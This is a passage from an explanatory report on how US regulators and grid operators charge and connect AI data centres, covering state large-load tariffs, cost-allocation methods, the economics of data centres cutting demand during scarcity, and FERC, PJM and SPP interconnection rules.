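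Even with the tariff, AEP Ohio expects about 18,000 MW of projects by 2035, compared with a recent peak of 8,000 to 10,500 MW for all its customers, according to the radio station WOWO. Roughly two-thirds of the 18,000 MW comes from contracts that predate the tariff. The new terms don't apply to those sites unless they expand by more than 25 MW, so the old rules would largely govern any loss if they close early.

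In April 2026, Ohio's utilities commission added to the existing terms by approving a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centres (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026).

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas took a lighter approach in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. It covers new sites of 75 MW or more on the ERCOT grid. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove that they control the site, and disclose any similar request for electric service elsewhere in the state. They must also contribute to the utility's cost of connecting the site and make a financial commitment, such as security for each megawatt or a payment towards construction.

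The Texas law sets no minimum monthly payment or contract length, and it leaves most of the amounts to the state's utility commission. Its study fee resembles AEP Ohio's, but requests to connect in Texas had passed 438,000 MW by mid-2026, before ERCOT applied stricter tests to the first group. The comparison with Ohio is loose, because the commission needed time to turn the law into rules, but it supports the view that long contracts screen out more projects than study fees do.

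Senate Bill 6 may have a larger effect on who pays for the network. It required the commission to review the four-peak formula and to amend its rules by the end of 2026. The review covers whether every large customer contributes enough, and whether customers should pay part of the charge even if they switch off at the peaks.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. In the pledge, which is under 500 words long, they promised to pay for all the new power lines and equipment that their data centres require, to "bring, build, or buy" enough new generation to meet their demand, and to protect other Americans from price increases.

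The pledge is voluntary, so it doesn't cover developers who haven't signed, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty unless a regulator or a contract imposes one. It also leaves the hardest questions unanswered, such as how to tell which upgrades a data centre requires when a line serves many customers.

A company may not be free to keep the second promise by arranging its own power supply. An essay in American Affairs reports that more than half the states don't let a data centre do this without the local utility's agreement, although Utah and West Virginia have recently moved to allow it. The essay argues that states should give data centres this right and then require them to use it.

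Most of the action since then has come from regulators. PJM's planned purchase of new supply and its market monitor's rival proposal are both meant to charge data centres for new plants. In Virginia, about four months after signing the pledge, Google and Amazon asked for the up-front payments for connections to be voluntary, but the commission made them mandatory. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission has issued a model tariff as guidance for the state's utilities, after finding broad agreement that large customers should pay the costs they cause. That agreement does not settle how to measure those costs.

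### Average cost, added cost or willingness to pay

Most large-load tariffs charge average embedded cost, the same historical average used for ordinary rates. A minimum payment guarantees that the utility collects more of that charge, but it doesn't change how regulators calculate it.

American Affairs compares two 500 MW data centres, one that needs $1 billion of new equipment and one on an old industrial site that needs $100 million. At the $10 rate used above, an 85% minimum guarantees $51 million a year from each. Financed at 8% over 40 years, the equipment costs about $84 million a year at the first site and $8 million at the second. Other customers could lose $33 million a year on the first and gain $43 million on the second. Because the minimum is the same at both, the developer has no reason to prefer the cheaper site. The essay cites an analysis of seven projects around Chicago that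 found gaps in both directions, some of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Charging data centres their **incremental cost**, the amount that one more customer adds to the utility's spending, steers developers towards places with spare capacity. It also leaves other customers no worse off, as long as the estimate is right. But it may seem too generous, because a data centre that fits into existing capacity would pay almost nothing for a network that others have financed for decades. *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, from the environmental group NRDC, therefore proposes charging data centres at least their incremental cost plus the share of fixed costs that other large customers pay.

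NRDC sets the upper limit on the charge at **what the data centre's operator is willing to pay**. An operator that needs a site close to users in California may accept a high charge, while one in Virginia could threaten to move to another state. NRDC would counter such threats with a minimum standard shared among states. The cost of on-site generation also limits the charge. It was about $79/MWh in the earlier example, so a grid charge well above that would lead some developers to leave the grid and contribute nothing to it.

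An auction could reveal how much data centres are willing to pay for new transmission capacity. American Affairs proposes an "open season", which gas pipeline companies hold before they build. The transmission company would publish a plan for new capacity, data centres would make binding bids, and the company would choose the combination of projects with the highest value per megawatt, net of the cost of serving them. It would build only if the bids exceeded that cost, and any surplus would lower other customers' bills. Winners could sell their rights to the capacity but could not leave them unused.

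This is the most promising of the three methods where capacity is scarce, because it ranks projects by value instead of by their place in a queue. However, the essay does not address the risk that a monopoly selling access earns more when access stays scarce. A regulator would have to make sure that the plan offered all the capacity worth building. If all the surplus went to other customers, the utility would have less reason to withhold capacity, but those customers might then oppose expansion themselves.

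### Costs that no single customer causes

Incremental cost is clear for a substation beside one data centre but much less clear for lines further away. Suppose a network has room for 600 MW and two data centres of 500 MW each apply. The first fits without an upgrade, but the second requires a new $1 billion line. If they had applied in the opposite order, the other company would have faced the bill. Neither data centre causes the cost alone, and the line may also serve new homes or connect a wind farm.

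One solution, suggested by American Affairs, is for a data centre to pay first and receive refunds as other customers begin to use the line, with the regulator deciding how much they benefit. Another is to charge data centres as a group for shared upgrades, which the Virginia commission has said it may consider for Dominion's new class. Group charging is easier to apply because it avoids arguments about who came first, but it reflects location less accurately, since a data centre in a cheap location would help pay for upgrades in an expensive one.

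Generation has the same problem, because Dominion's new class will pay an average that mixes old plants with newer, more expensive ones. The campaign group Clean Virginia complains in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) that the commission won't decide how to assign generation costs until Dominion's 2027 rate case. The complaint is fair, since the minimum payment guarantees 60% of a charge that may be too low.

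### Is it fair to single out data centres?

The Ohio commission considered two settlements, according to its announcement (PUCO 2025). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a manufacturers' group backed one that would have covered any new customer above 50 MW, but only where the utility could prove that transmission capacity was short. The commission chose the other, which covers only data centres and had the support of AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart.

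The manufacturers took the case to the Ohio Supreme Court. In an appeal quoted by The Marietta Times, they ask which type of business is "next on the utility's chopping block". The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) warns that the decision sets a precedent for higher charges on other heavy users. The case was still pending in March 2026, when the consumer advocate filed a brief supporting the tariff, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

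Ohio law allows different treatment of customers if there is a reasonable basis for it. The commission noted that data centres accounted for 4,000 of the 4,400 MW of new demand under contract in central Ohio, and said that they run constantly and can't move their use away from peak hours. The contract figures show who is causing the present shortage, but a new steelworks of the same size would need the same lines. Constant use is a doubtful reason for different treatment, because some computing can wait, and steady demand normally makes better use of a line than demand with sharp peaks.

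The commission's best argument is that data centres share the same risks. If one car factory closes, a growing food company may take up the capacity, but a fall in demand for AI or a jump in chip efficiency could shrink many data centres at once. That justifies requiring more collateral from data centres than from a mixed group of factories, but not charging them a different price for the same use of the grid.

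AEP's sister companies in Indiana and West Virginia agreed to terms based on size alone. Dominion's tariff also avoids naming an industry, though its 75% load factor threshold covers few customers other than data centres. A factory that reserves 100 MW and runs one shift a day therefore avoids the minimum payments, even though it leaves its capacity idle for longer than a data centre does.

### What a retail tariff can't reach

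Even a perfect retail tariff would cover only the utility's own costs, and AEP Ohio's customers get their power from the PJM market. The rise in PJM's capacity price since 2024/25 adds about $1.1 billion a year to the cost of 10,000 MW of capacity, and AEP Ohio's minimum payments recover none of that increase.

Ohio has tried to limit the effect of data centres on households that don't choose their own electricity supplier. AEP Ohio buys power for these households through auctions, and a large data centre that joined this default service could make it more expensive. In August 2026 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered protections against this (Ford, 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*). PUCO says the cost of serving data centres will not affect others on the default rate. But households and data centres still draw on the same regional supply,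 so the wholesale price can rise for both.

State regulators also lack authority over some of the costs. Two groups that supply Ohio's co-operatives and city-owned utilities asked the state commission to make sure that data centres' minimum payments would reduce the wholesale transmission charges the groups' members pay. The commission declined because federal regulators control those charges.

A data centre's own supply contract may not solve the problem either. NRDC points out that if the contract is with a plant that would have been built anyway, the data centre has only outbid other buyers for its power. The contract holds down the regional price only if it leads to a plant that would not otherwise be built, or if the data centre uses less power when supply is short.

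## Would data centres use less power when it is scarce?

Hourly prices alone would rarely lead an AI data centre to use less power. Its chips earn so much more than their electricity costs that, except in the most expensive hours, the owner would lose money by stopping them. Owners have a stronger reason to cut back if a charge is concentrated in a few dozen hours a year, or if cutting back could get them connected to the grid sooner. Even then, owners may prefer to keep computing and run on batteries or diesel generators.

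### What a megawatt-hour of computing is worth

The rental market for AI chips gives a rough value for the work a data centre gives up when it stops. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The chip draws about 0.7 kW at full power. Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, add 30% for the rest of the server and another 20% to 35% for cooling and electrical losses, which brings the total to between 1.1 and 1.2 kW. Dividing the rent by the power gives the value of the computing:

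$2.74 per hour ÷ 1.1 kW ≈ $2.50 per kWh = $2,500/MWh

The table shows how the result changes with the rent and with a higher estimate of power use.

| Rent per chip-hour | Power per chip | Value of computing |
|---|---|---|
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | 1.1 kW | $3,210/MWh |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 1.1 kW | $2,490/MWh |
| $2.74 | 1.4 kW | $1,960/MWh |
| $2.00 | 1.4 kW | $1,430/MWh |
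| $1.45 (cheaper one-year contracts, late 2025) | 1.4 kW | $1,040/MWh |

GPU rents change quickly. One-year H100 contracts mostly cost $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, when short-term rentals had sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. If rents fell by half, the value of a megawatt-hour of computing would too.

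At $100/MWh, power for an H100 costs 11 cents an hour, or 4% of the rent. An owner who paid the hourly price would lose money by stopping the chip unless the price rose above about $2,500/MWh. If the idle chip stayed switched on, it would still draw about a fifth of its full power, which raises the break-even price to about $3,100. In ERCOT, where the price can reach $5,000, stopping would pay in a severe shortage. In the markets FERC regulates, plants' offers can't set a price above $2,000, so stopping would pay only if shortage rules pushed the price above break-even.

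These figures assume the work is lost. Delaying it costs much less if it can run later on chips that would otherwise be idle, and many chips that handle users' requests are idle at night. But a training run that already uses all its chips around the clock has no spare hours, so a three-hour pause makes it finish three hours later.

*The Good Citizen Paradox* (Royal, 2026) starts from AI companies' revenue and gets a much wider range. Operators could afford about $250/MWh for simple AI services, about $6,350 for the average workload, and $49,000 to more than $74,000 for the most valuable training and inference. By comparison, aluminium smelters shut down at $60 to $80/MWh and steel furnaces at $100 to $160. The highest AI figures overstate the cost of a pause when chips can be rented elsewhere, because the company could replace the lost computing for $2.74 an hour. They are more relevant when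 the rental market has sold out, as it had in early 2026.

Texas power prices have exceeded $4,700/MWh, and Royal's estimates include data-centre work worth only $250/MWh, so Royal's conclusion that no realistic price spike would make a data centre cut its demand is too strong. Royal warns more convincingly that as data centres replace factories that used to shut down when power became expensive, the price has to rise further during a shortage before anyone cuts back.

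The essay also argues that fixed-price contracts near $50/MWh, on-site plants and flexible computing hide what data centres could pay, and so delay investment in new supply. But investors need a price that covers the cost of a plant, and knowing that a customer could pay fifty times more would not get them a turbine sooner. A fixed-price contract can also preserve the incentive to use less power when it is scarce, if the data centre can sell unused power back at the market price.

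### Charges that could change the decision

PJM's latest capacity price comes to $118,625 per MW each year. If a data centre could avoid it by stopping for 20 hours, it would save about $5,900 for each megawatt-hour it gave up, more than twice the $2,500 value of the computing. If it had to stop for 100 hours, it would save only about $1,200 per megawatt-hour. The break-even point is about 47 hours.

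By the same measure, a site full of H100s that stopped for the 100 scarce hours in the first worked example would save $84,000 but lose about $250,000 of work, so stopping wouldn't be worthwhile. If computing is worth $2,500/MWh and the scarcity price is $840/MWh, it is efficient for the data centre to pay and keep running while someone with a less valuable use cuts back, so the data centre's lack of response doesn't mean the price has failed.

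*Pricing Scarcity* (Ferraro, 2026), a paper for the free-market Goldwater Institute, proposes that large users face real-time prices, extra charges at peak times, or contracts that let the utility interrupt their supply. Real-time prices would probably reduce AI sites' power use the least, unless regulators let them rise well above $2,500. A peak charge can be large enough to reduce use because it concentrates a year's fixed costs in a few hours.

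An earlier connection is worth far more. One megawatt of H100s rents for about $22 million a year. A data centre that agreed to lose 0.5% of its computing each year, or 44 hours at full power, would give up about $109,000 a year per megawatt. Even if only a tenth of its revenue were profit, the profit from opening one year sooner would cover 20 years of such cuts.

### Ways to cut demand

Pausing suits training and other batch work, although a sudden stop loses any work done since the last save. A site that mainly handles user requests has less work it can pause.

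Operators can also **cap the power** of each chip, which slows the work without stopping it. For inference, they can process requests in larger batches. Pyltsov and Zeng point out that larger batches use less energy per word generated but make each user wait longer.

**Moving work** to another region requires idle chips there and users who can tolerate the extra delay. It pays only if power is cheaper there when the work runs. Pan and colleagues compared Texas prices with those in Michigan and New York in July 2025. The average hourly gap was about $40/MWh in both cases. Texas was nearly always cheaper than New York, so a company choosing between them would simply run its work in Texas. Texas and Michigan kept alternating as the cheaper region, so a company could gain by moving work back and forth. But $40 is only 1.6% of $2,500, so moving would not pay if it slowed the work by more than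 that.

**Batteries** let a data centre keep computing while it draws less from the grid. Pan and colleagues use an installed cost of $326 per kilowatt-hour, so a battery that supplies 1 MW for four hours costs about $1.3 million, or about $152,000 a year when spread over 15 years at 8%. The battery costs less than the lost work if the site would otherwise have to stop for more than about 61 hours a year. That threshold is lower if the battery also earns money by trading power at other times.

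**Backup generators** are usually the cheapest option for the owner, because most data centres already have them. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per MWh, so at $4 a gallon the fuel costs about $280/MWh. Running for 44 hours would cost about $12,000 per megawatt, compared with $109,000 of lost computing. But diesel engines emit soot and nitrogen oxides, often near homes and on hot days when the air is already bad, and the owner doesn't pay for the harm to neighbours. A high scarcity price without a charge for pollution would therefore encourage data centres to burn more diesel, although air-quality permits limit how long most generators may run outside an emergency.

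Contracts also give companies a reason to use batteries and generators rather than pause computing. According to Royal, cloud companies often promise customers that computing will be available at least 99.99% of the time and pay damages if it isn't. That allows about 53 minutes of interruption a year. To cut its grid demand for 44 hours and keep that promise, a company would have to use another source of power or move the work.

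The best-known field trial took place in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. In *AI data centres as grid-interactive assets* (2026), Colangelo and colleagues report that their software cut the power used by 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand, while the jobs still met the test's service requirements. At 1.4 kW per chip, the whole group would draw less than 0.4 MW. The trial therefore shows that the controls work, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform on a 500 MW campus with paying customers.

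Much larger reductions have happened by accident. Mughees and colleagues describe a line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 that led many data centres to switch to backup power at once, which cut demand on the grid by about 1.5 GW. The 3 GW loss there came two years later. Such cuts would help in a shortage only if the grid operator controlled their timing.

### How much new load could the grid take?

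Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a study from Duke University, estimated how much new demand existing US power systems could serve if it sometimes switched off. They examined 22 regional systems that together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. For each one, they added a constant load to past hourly demand and cut it whenever the total exceeded the seasonal peak that planners already prepare for. They then increased the load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly energy use:

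Σ max(0, Dₜ + L − P) = c × L × 8,760

Here Dₜ is existing demand in hour t, L is the new load, P is the planned peak, and c is the share of the new load's energy that the operator cuts.

Suppose a power system is designed for a peak of 1,000 MW, and demand exceeds 900 MW in only 40 hours a year, averaging 950 MW during those hours. A new 100 MW load could run in full the rest of the year. In those 40 hours it would have to cut its use by 50 MW on average, or 2,000 MWh in total, which is 0.23% of the 876,000 MWh it would otherwise use in a year.

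| Energy cut | New load nationwide | New load in PJM | New load in ERCOT | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 6.5 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 10.0 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 14.7 GW | 2.5 hours |

The lowest national figure is larger than the 52 GW by which Smith and colleagues expect data centres' average demand to grow between 2024 and 2030. Ferraro cites a similar IEA finding that existing systems could accommodate projected data-centre growth until 2035 if the sites cut or moved demand in about 1% of hours. But the spare capacity isn't always where developers want it. Even in the 1% case, Texas would have room for only 14.7 GW, compared with the roughly 205 GW of projects eligible for ERCOT's first group study.

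Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and say the country would still need new plants and lines. Their calculation assumes that power can flow freely within each region. In the Texas simulation by Zhou and colleagues, however, the existing grid could serve nearly all of a 5 GW load at Houston but very little of the same load at Childress.

Some of the cuts would also have to be deep. In nearly 90% of the affected hours, the new load could keep running at half power or more. But when existing demand reaches the planned peak, the new load would have to stop drawing power from the grid completely. A site that can only cut its use by 25%, as in the Phoenix trial, would need batteries or generators to cover the rest.

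The calculation also uses past demand, whereas a grid operator has to act on a forecast, and a power plant can fail without warning. It assumes that plants can start and change their output as quickly as necessary. A data centre might need hours of notice to move work elsewhere, but only seconds to switch to a battery. The average cut is short enough for a four-hour battery, but during cold spells cuts could come morning and evening for several days, leaving little time to recharge.

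Finally, every site has to comply. If a tenth of the 17.8 GW in PJM kept running at the peak, the region would be 1.8 GW short, and the operator might have to disconnect other customers. Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare* reports that there is little data on how many data centres are trying flexible operation, although Norris says it is already happening. In PJM, the amount of demand response on offer has fallen since 2024/25 despite much higher prices, so paying sites to volunteer may not be enough.

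The estimate covers only whether the system could serve the load, not what the power would cost. A grid with 76 GW of extra demand would run its expensive plants much more often, so wholesale prices could rise for everyone even if the data centres switched off at every peak.

### When many data centres chase the same cheap hours

A company may not help the grid by moving its work to times and places where power is cheap. In the Texas simulation by Pan and colleagues, each of the six operators scheduled a week of jobs to maximise revenue minus power cost. Jobs could pause, use more or fewer processors, move between the operator's sites, and finish up to a day late.

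The researchers then fed the resulting demand into a model of the Texas network with 1,890 lines. The table uses summer prices and compares three kinds of flexibility with a schedule that ignores prices. Congestion is the number of hours each line was full, added up over all lines.

| What operators could change | Power cost | Congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, with each job staying where it starts | −10.4% | −33.5% |
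| Location, within the original deadlines | −13.3% | −15.5% |
| Both | −17.6% | +0.1% |

Each kind of flexibility relieved the grid by itself, but the combination helped only the operators. With both, they could concentrate work at the cheapest sites in the cheapest hours, which relieved 1,689 line-hours of congestion but created 1,699. This tally counts an hour of congestion that costs the system $1 the same as one that costs $10,000, so it doesn't show whether the total cost of congestion rose or fell.

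Prices stayed fixed in the Texas model, so the team built a second one, with 48 sites on a simplified national grid. In each of six rounds, the operators scheduled their work and the model then recalculated prices. The average price difference between sites fell by 5.3%. At one location in Texas, a period of near-zero prices rose to about $10/MWh as data centres shifted work to use the cheap power.

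This reduced the income of batteries, which buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. A 1 MW battery in Texas could earn $103 in the modelled week, down from $154. In a rough extrapolation, the time to recover its cost rose from about 12 years to 17, longer than its assumed life of 15. The effect was smaller in Michigan and almost zero in California.

Flexible data centres would do part of the batteries' job, so narrower price gaps aren't a problem in themselves. But if data centres drive out batteries by buying power in the cheap hours, the grid could lack the resource it most needs in a severe shortage, when data centres might keep running because their computing is too valuable to stop.

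The simulation probably overstates how much AI companies would shift their computing in response to electricity prices. Moving and interrupting jobs cost nothing in the model, and the jobs came from a cloud service that sells interruptible computing, so they were more flexible than most. Operators also had to complete only 95% of the work, and all of them completed exactly that much, as if the last 5% were worth less than the electricity it would use. That makes no sense for chips that earn $2,500 per megawatt-hour. Even when operators had to finish everything on time, however, they saved 13.3% at summer prices and 18.4% at winter prices.

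Some of the trouble comes from data centres reacting separately to prices the grid operator has already published. If each data centre instead submitted a bid stating how much power it would use at each price, the auction could take all the bids into account before setting the price. ERCOT already lets some large users bid this way, and has said that having more of them do so would be best for reliability, according to Norris and colleagues.

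Without such bids, a grid operator would have to predict the response, which is difficult without knowing what jobs are waiting. Pan and colleagues tested simpler models that knew only each site's total energy use and power limits. The models' estimates of power cost were within 3% to 4% of the true figure, but their predictions of hourly demand at one large site were off by an average of 0.36 GW. AI companies have commercial reasons not to share the job details that would correct these errors.

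### Showing scarcity to the users of computing

Even if a data centre pays the hourly power price, its customers usually pay a fixed rate per chip-hour or per token, the word fragment that language models read and write. So a user who is willing to wait until midnight has no reason to say so. In November 2026, Pyltsov and Zeng proposed setting the prices of computing and electricity together, in a single calculation.

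Users would state what they are willing to pay for different kinds of request, and the calculation would choose which power plants to run, which requests to serve and where. Leaving out small network costs, the price of a request is:

price = energy used × (local power price + value of site power) + chip time × value of chips

The value of site power is what one more megawatt-hour would be worth when the site is using all the power its connection allows. The value of chips is what one more hour of chip time would be worth when every chip is busy. Each is zero when there is spare capacity of that kind. A user could therefore tell whether a high price came from the grid, the connection or a shortage of chips.

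They tested the idea on a small standard test grid with three 25 MW data centres running an open language model on H100s. Users sent three kinds of request: conversation, work by AI agents, and offline jobs that could tolerate a long delay. In one test, the lines into the area around one site could carry only 30% of their normal flow for six hours. The table compares the busiest hour with and without that limit.

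| | Normal | Restricted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Power price at the site | $56.60/MWh | $2,413/MWh |
| Power used by the site | 21.8 MW | 12.1 MW |
| Price of conversation, per million tokens | $0.007 | $0.270 |
| Price of offline work, per million tokens | $0.006 | $0.219 |
| Conversation requests served at all sites | 100% | 100% |
| Offline requests served at all sites | 100% | 86.2% |

The site cut its power use by almost half, while every conversation and agent request still went through. Conversations stayed at the affected site because the other sites were too far away to answer quickly enough. Other work moved to the remaining sites until they were full, and then the offline users with the lowest bids dropped out. Those users bid between $0.20 and $0.45 per million tokens. Using the energy figures in the table, that is roughly $2,000 to $4,000 per megawatt-hour, close to the value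 implied by H100 rents.

The response depended on spare chips at the other two sites and on a power price that rose above $2,000. The model also covers only short-run costs. At $0.007 per million tokens, a company would never recover what it paid for its chips, so it would need a separate fixed charge. The model treats each hour separately, so offline users can give up but can't wait, although waiting is the main thing the price should encourage. A real version would also require grid operators and AI companies to share information, though Pyltsov and Zeng think they could exchange prices and quantities without revealing their full models.

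Cloud companies could try a simpler version on their own. Some already sell interruptible computing at a discount, and could tie the interruptions to shortages on the grid. The discount would have to be large enough to compensate users for the delay, but smaller than what the company saves on charges or generator fuel.

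## On what terms should a data centre be connected to the grid?

An AI company usually gains more from connecting a year sooner than it could save on electricity, so the terms of connection affect its choices more than hourly prices do. Yet access to the grid depends mostly on an applicant's place in a queue, regardless of how much others would pay to go first. US regulators have been rewriting the connection rules since October 2025. Most of the changes offer a faster connection to data centres that accept interruptions to their power supply or bring new power plants.

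### What a queue costs

In PJM, a data centre's utility normally notifies the grid operator of the new demand, and engineers work out whether the network needs upgrades. If it does, a large data centre that wants full service will probably have to wait until the upgrades are finished, according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. The charges the data centre pays reflect the cost of the wires, not the value of connecting sooner.

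The order of the queue matters when applicants value speed differently. Suppose a site has room for 500 MW now and another 500 MW in three years, and two companies each want 500 MW. A chemical works that would make a profit of $100 million a year applied first. An AI company that would make $1.1 billion a year, a tenth of what 500 MW of H100 chips would rent for, applied a month later. Waiting three years would lose the AI company $3.3 billion of profit, but the chemical works only $300 million. Connecting the chemical works first therefore wastes $3 billion. Both companies would be better off if they swapped places and the AI company paid the chemical works any sum between $300 million and $3.3 billion.

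A free place in the queue also encourages developers to apply early and in several areas, which is one reason requests overstate demand. But a queue is simple and hard to manipulate, and it doesn't favour the richest applicant.

### Federal and state powers

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales, local wires and the construction of power plants mostly to the states. A data centre connected to a high-voltage line falls under both federal and state authority, because the line is part of an interstate network and the data centre usually buys its power at retail.

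On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard procedures and contracts for connecting large loads to the transmission system. He also proposed that engineers study large loads together with power plants, because siting them together can reduce the upgrades that either would need alone. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the directive and the decisions that followed.

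### Data centres beside power plants

FERC's first major decision after the directive concerned data centres built beside power plants, known as co-location. Such a site can take most of its power directly from the plant and the rest from the grid. On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's rules for these sites unjust and unreasonable, which is the legal test for changing them. The rules were unclear about how much grid service a site had to buy, and offered no suitable service to sites willing to limit their use of the grid. FERC told PJM to offer four options, described in *FERC opens new paths for co-located loads in PJM* from the legal publisher Mondaq.

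A 500 MW data centre beside a new 450 MW gas plant would need 50 MW from the grid on a normal day. With **network service**, PJM plans for the full 500 MW and bills the site on that basis. The grid then has to supply all 500 MW if the plant breaks down.

**Interim non-firm service** lets a site that wants network service connect before the necessary upgrades are complete, if it accepts interruptions until then.

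With **firm contract demand service**, the site reserves a fixed amount of grid power, in this case 50 MW. PJM plans and buys capacity only for that amount and has no duty to supply more. If the plant fails, the data centre has to cut its demand to 50 MW or run on backup power.

**Non-firm contract demand service** lets a site pay for transmission as it uses it, without reserving any, but PJM doesn't have to supply it when the grid has no spare capacity. Under every option, the site pays for the second-by-second balancing of the grid and for the plants that could restart it after a total blackout, according to Mondaq's *FERC mandates new transmission services to accommodate data centers*.

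At PJM's latest capacity price, a data centre that reserves 50 MW instead of 500 MW pays about $6 million a year instead of $59 million, saving $53 million. The plant can't also promise the grid the 450 MW on which the data centre depends, so its owner gives up about $53 million in capacity payments. A company that owned both would therefore gain nothing on capacity, leaving aside PJM's adjustments for reserves and breakdowns. It would gain from lower transmission charges and, with a non-firm service, from opening earlier.

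FERC added a rule against what it calls toggling, or switching between firm and non-firm service to exploit the capacity market. Without it, a data centre could avoid capacity charges in expensive years and return to firm service in cheap ones, while others paid for the plants that made its return possible. FERC also rejected PJM's older rules that let large customers subtract their own generators' output when PJM calculated their grid use. It found that this shifted costs to others, according to the law firm Willkie's *FERC greenlights PJM co-located load framework in part* (2026).

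In its December order, FERC claimed authority over the power plant's connection and over the transmission service that supplies the data centre. It declined to settle who controls the connection of the data centre itself (Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*, 2026). In June 2026, FERC set rates and terms for the three new services and told PJM to make further changes (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC addresses arguments on rehearing and requires additional PJM tariff revisions*, 2026).

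### The Southwest Power Pool

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, proposed its own rules for large loads, whether or not they are beside a power plant. FERC approved the first set on January 14, 2026. They cover sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines and 10 MW or more on lower-voltage ones. FERC accepted up to three extra engineering studies for each site, on the grounds that large loads pose unusual risks to the system.

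SPP's operating rules require that the operator be able to disconnect a site remotely, and they normally bar the site from changing its demand by more than 20 MW a minute. In the earlier example, demand from a 500 MW campus running a single training job could drop by 375 MW within seconds. Under SPP's limit, that drop would have to take almost 19 minutes, so the campus would need batteries or software to smooth it.

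SPP charges a non-refundable fee of $10,000 and a deposit of $100,000 for the main study, plus another $200,000 if a site needs a more detailed study. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests. Ohio's experience suggests that deposits alone will do little, because developers there withdrew mainly when they faced years of minimum payments.

SPP has a separate, faster process for power plants that exist only to serve a nearby large load. The plant must be within two substations of the load and may send out only enough power to serve it. Because the plant doesn't seek to sell power across the region, SPP can study it without making it wait behind plants that do.

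On June 5, FERC approved a third element, which SPP calls conditional high impact large load service. It lets a large load connect before the power plants or lines needed for firm service are ready. The load receives power when the grid has some to spare, and SPP can interrupt it otherwise. The service lasts at most seven years, to push customers to secure a permanent supply.

### The orders of June 18

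FERC next ordered the regional grid operators to defend their rules for large loads or say how they would change them. It defined a large load as a new commercial or industrial site of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kilovolts and not beside a power plant. In its order to PJM, FERC asked how customers apply to connect such loads and how PJM studies them, who pays for network upgrades, what services flexible loads can buy, and how plants built near a large load can connect.

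The second subject is a gap that state tariffs can't close. A state can make a data centre guarantee its payments to a utility, but a neighbouring co-operative that uses the same transmission lines may receive none of that money. FERC asked for a standard contract to recover upgrade costs, and for a way to credit the payments against the charges that all transmission customers pay.

Buckeye Power, which supplies Ohio's co-operatives, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, mostly from data centres, had led to some $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Financed at 8% over 40 years, that would cost about $1 billion a year, or $100,000 a year for each new megawatt. Buckeye has an interest in a high figure, and other customers will use some of those lines.

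Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order still doesn't address how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The criticism is fair for upgrades that serve many customers, because a contract can guarantee that a data centre pays its share of a line only once someone has decided what that share is.

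The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. They also apply only to regional grid operators, so most of the Southeast has no equivalent rules yet. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC kept the Energy Department's proposal open for possible action in areas without such operators. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

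### The plan FERC rejected

On August 13, PJM filed a broader plan to address its capacity shortage. The plan would have applied to sites of 50 MW or more that opened after June 1, 2027. POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* describes it in detail.

PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would let a new data centre connect without enough supply of its own, but PJM could then call for cuts to the uncovered part of its demand in an emergency. A 500 MW site with 300 MW of qualifying supply, for example, would have 200 MW uncovered. PJM expected to use the cuts only when the grid ran short. It would tell each utility how much to cut, and states and utilities would decide which large loads were affected. Sites with backup generators could run on those instead.

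A data centre could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity or by receiving a share of the capacity from PJM's backstop purchase. The new capacity could come from several sources, but each megawatt could count only once. Its supplier generally had to offer it in PJM's auctions for ten years in a row and accept whatever price the auction set.

PJM would also have excluded uncovered new demand from its capacity auctions, starting with the 2029/30 delivery year. That part of the plan made economic sense for data centres that would rather stop running than pay for backup capacity.

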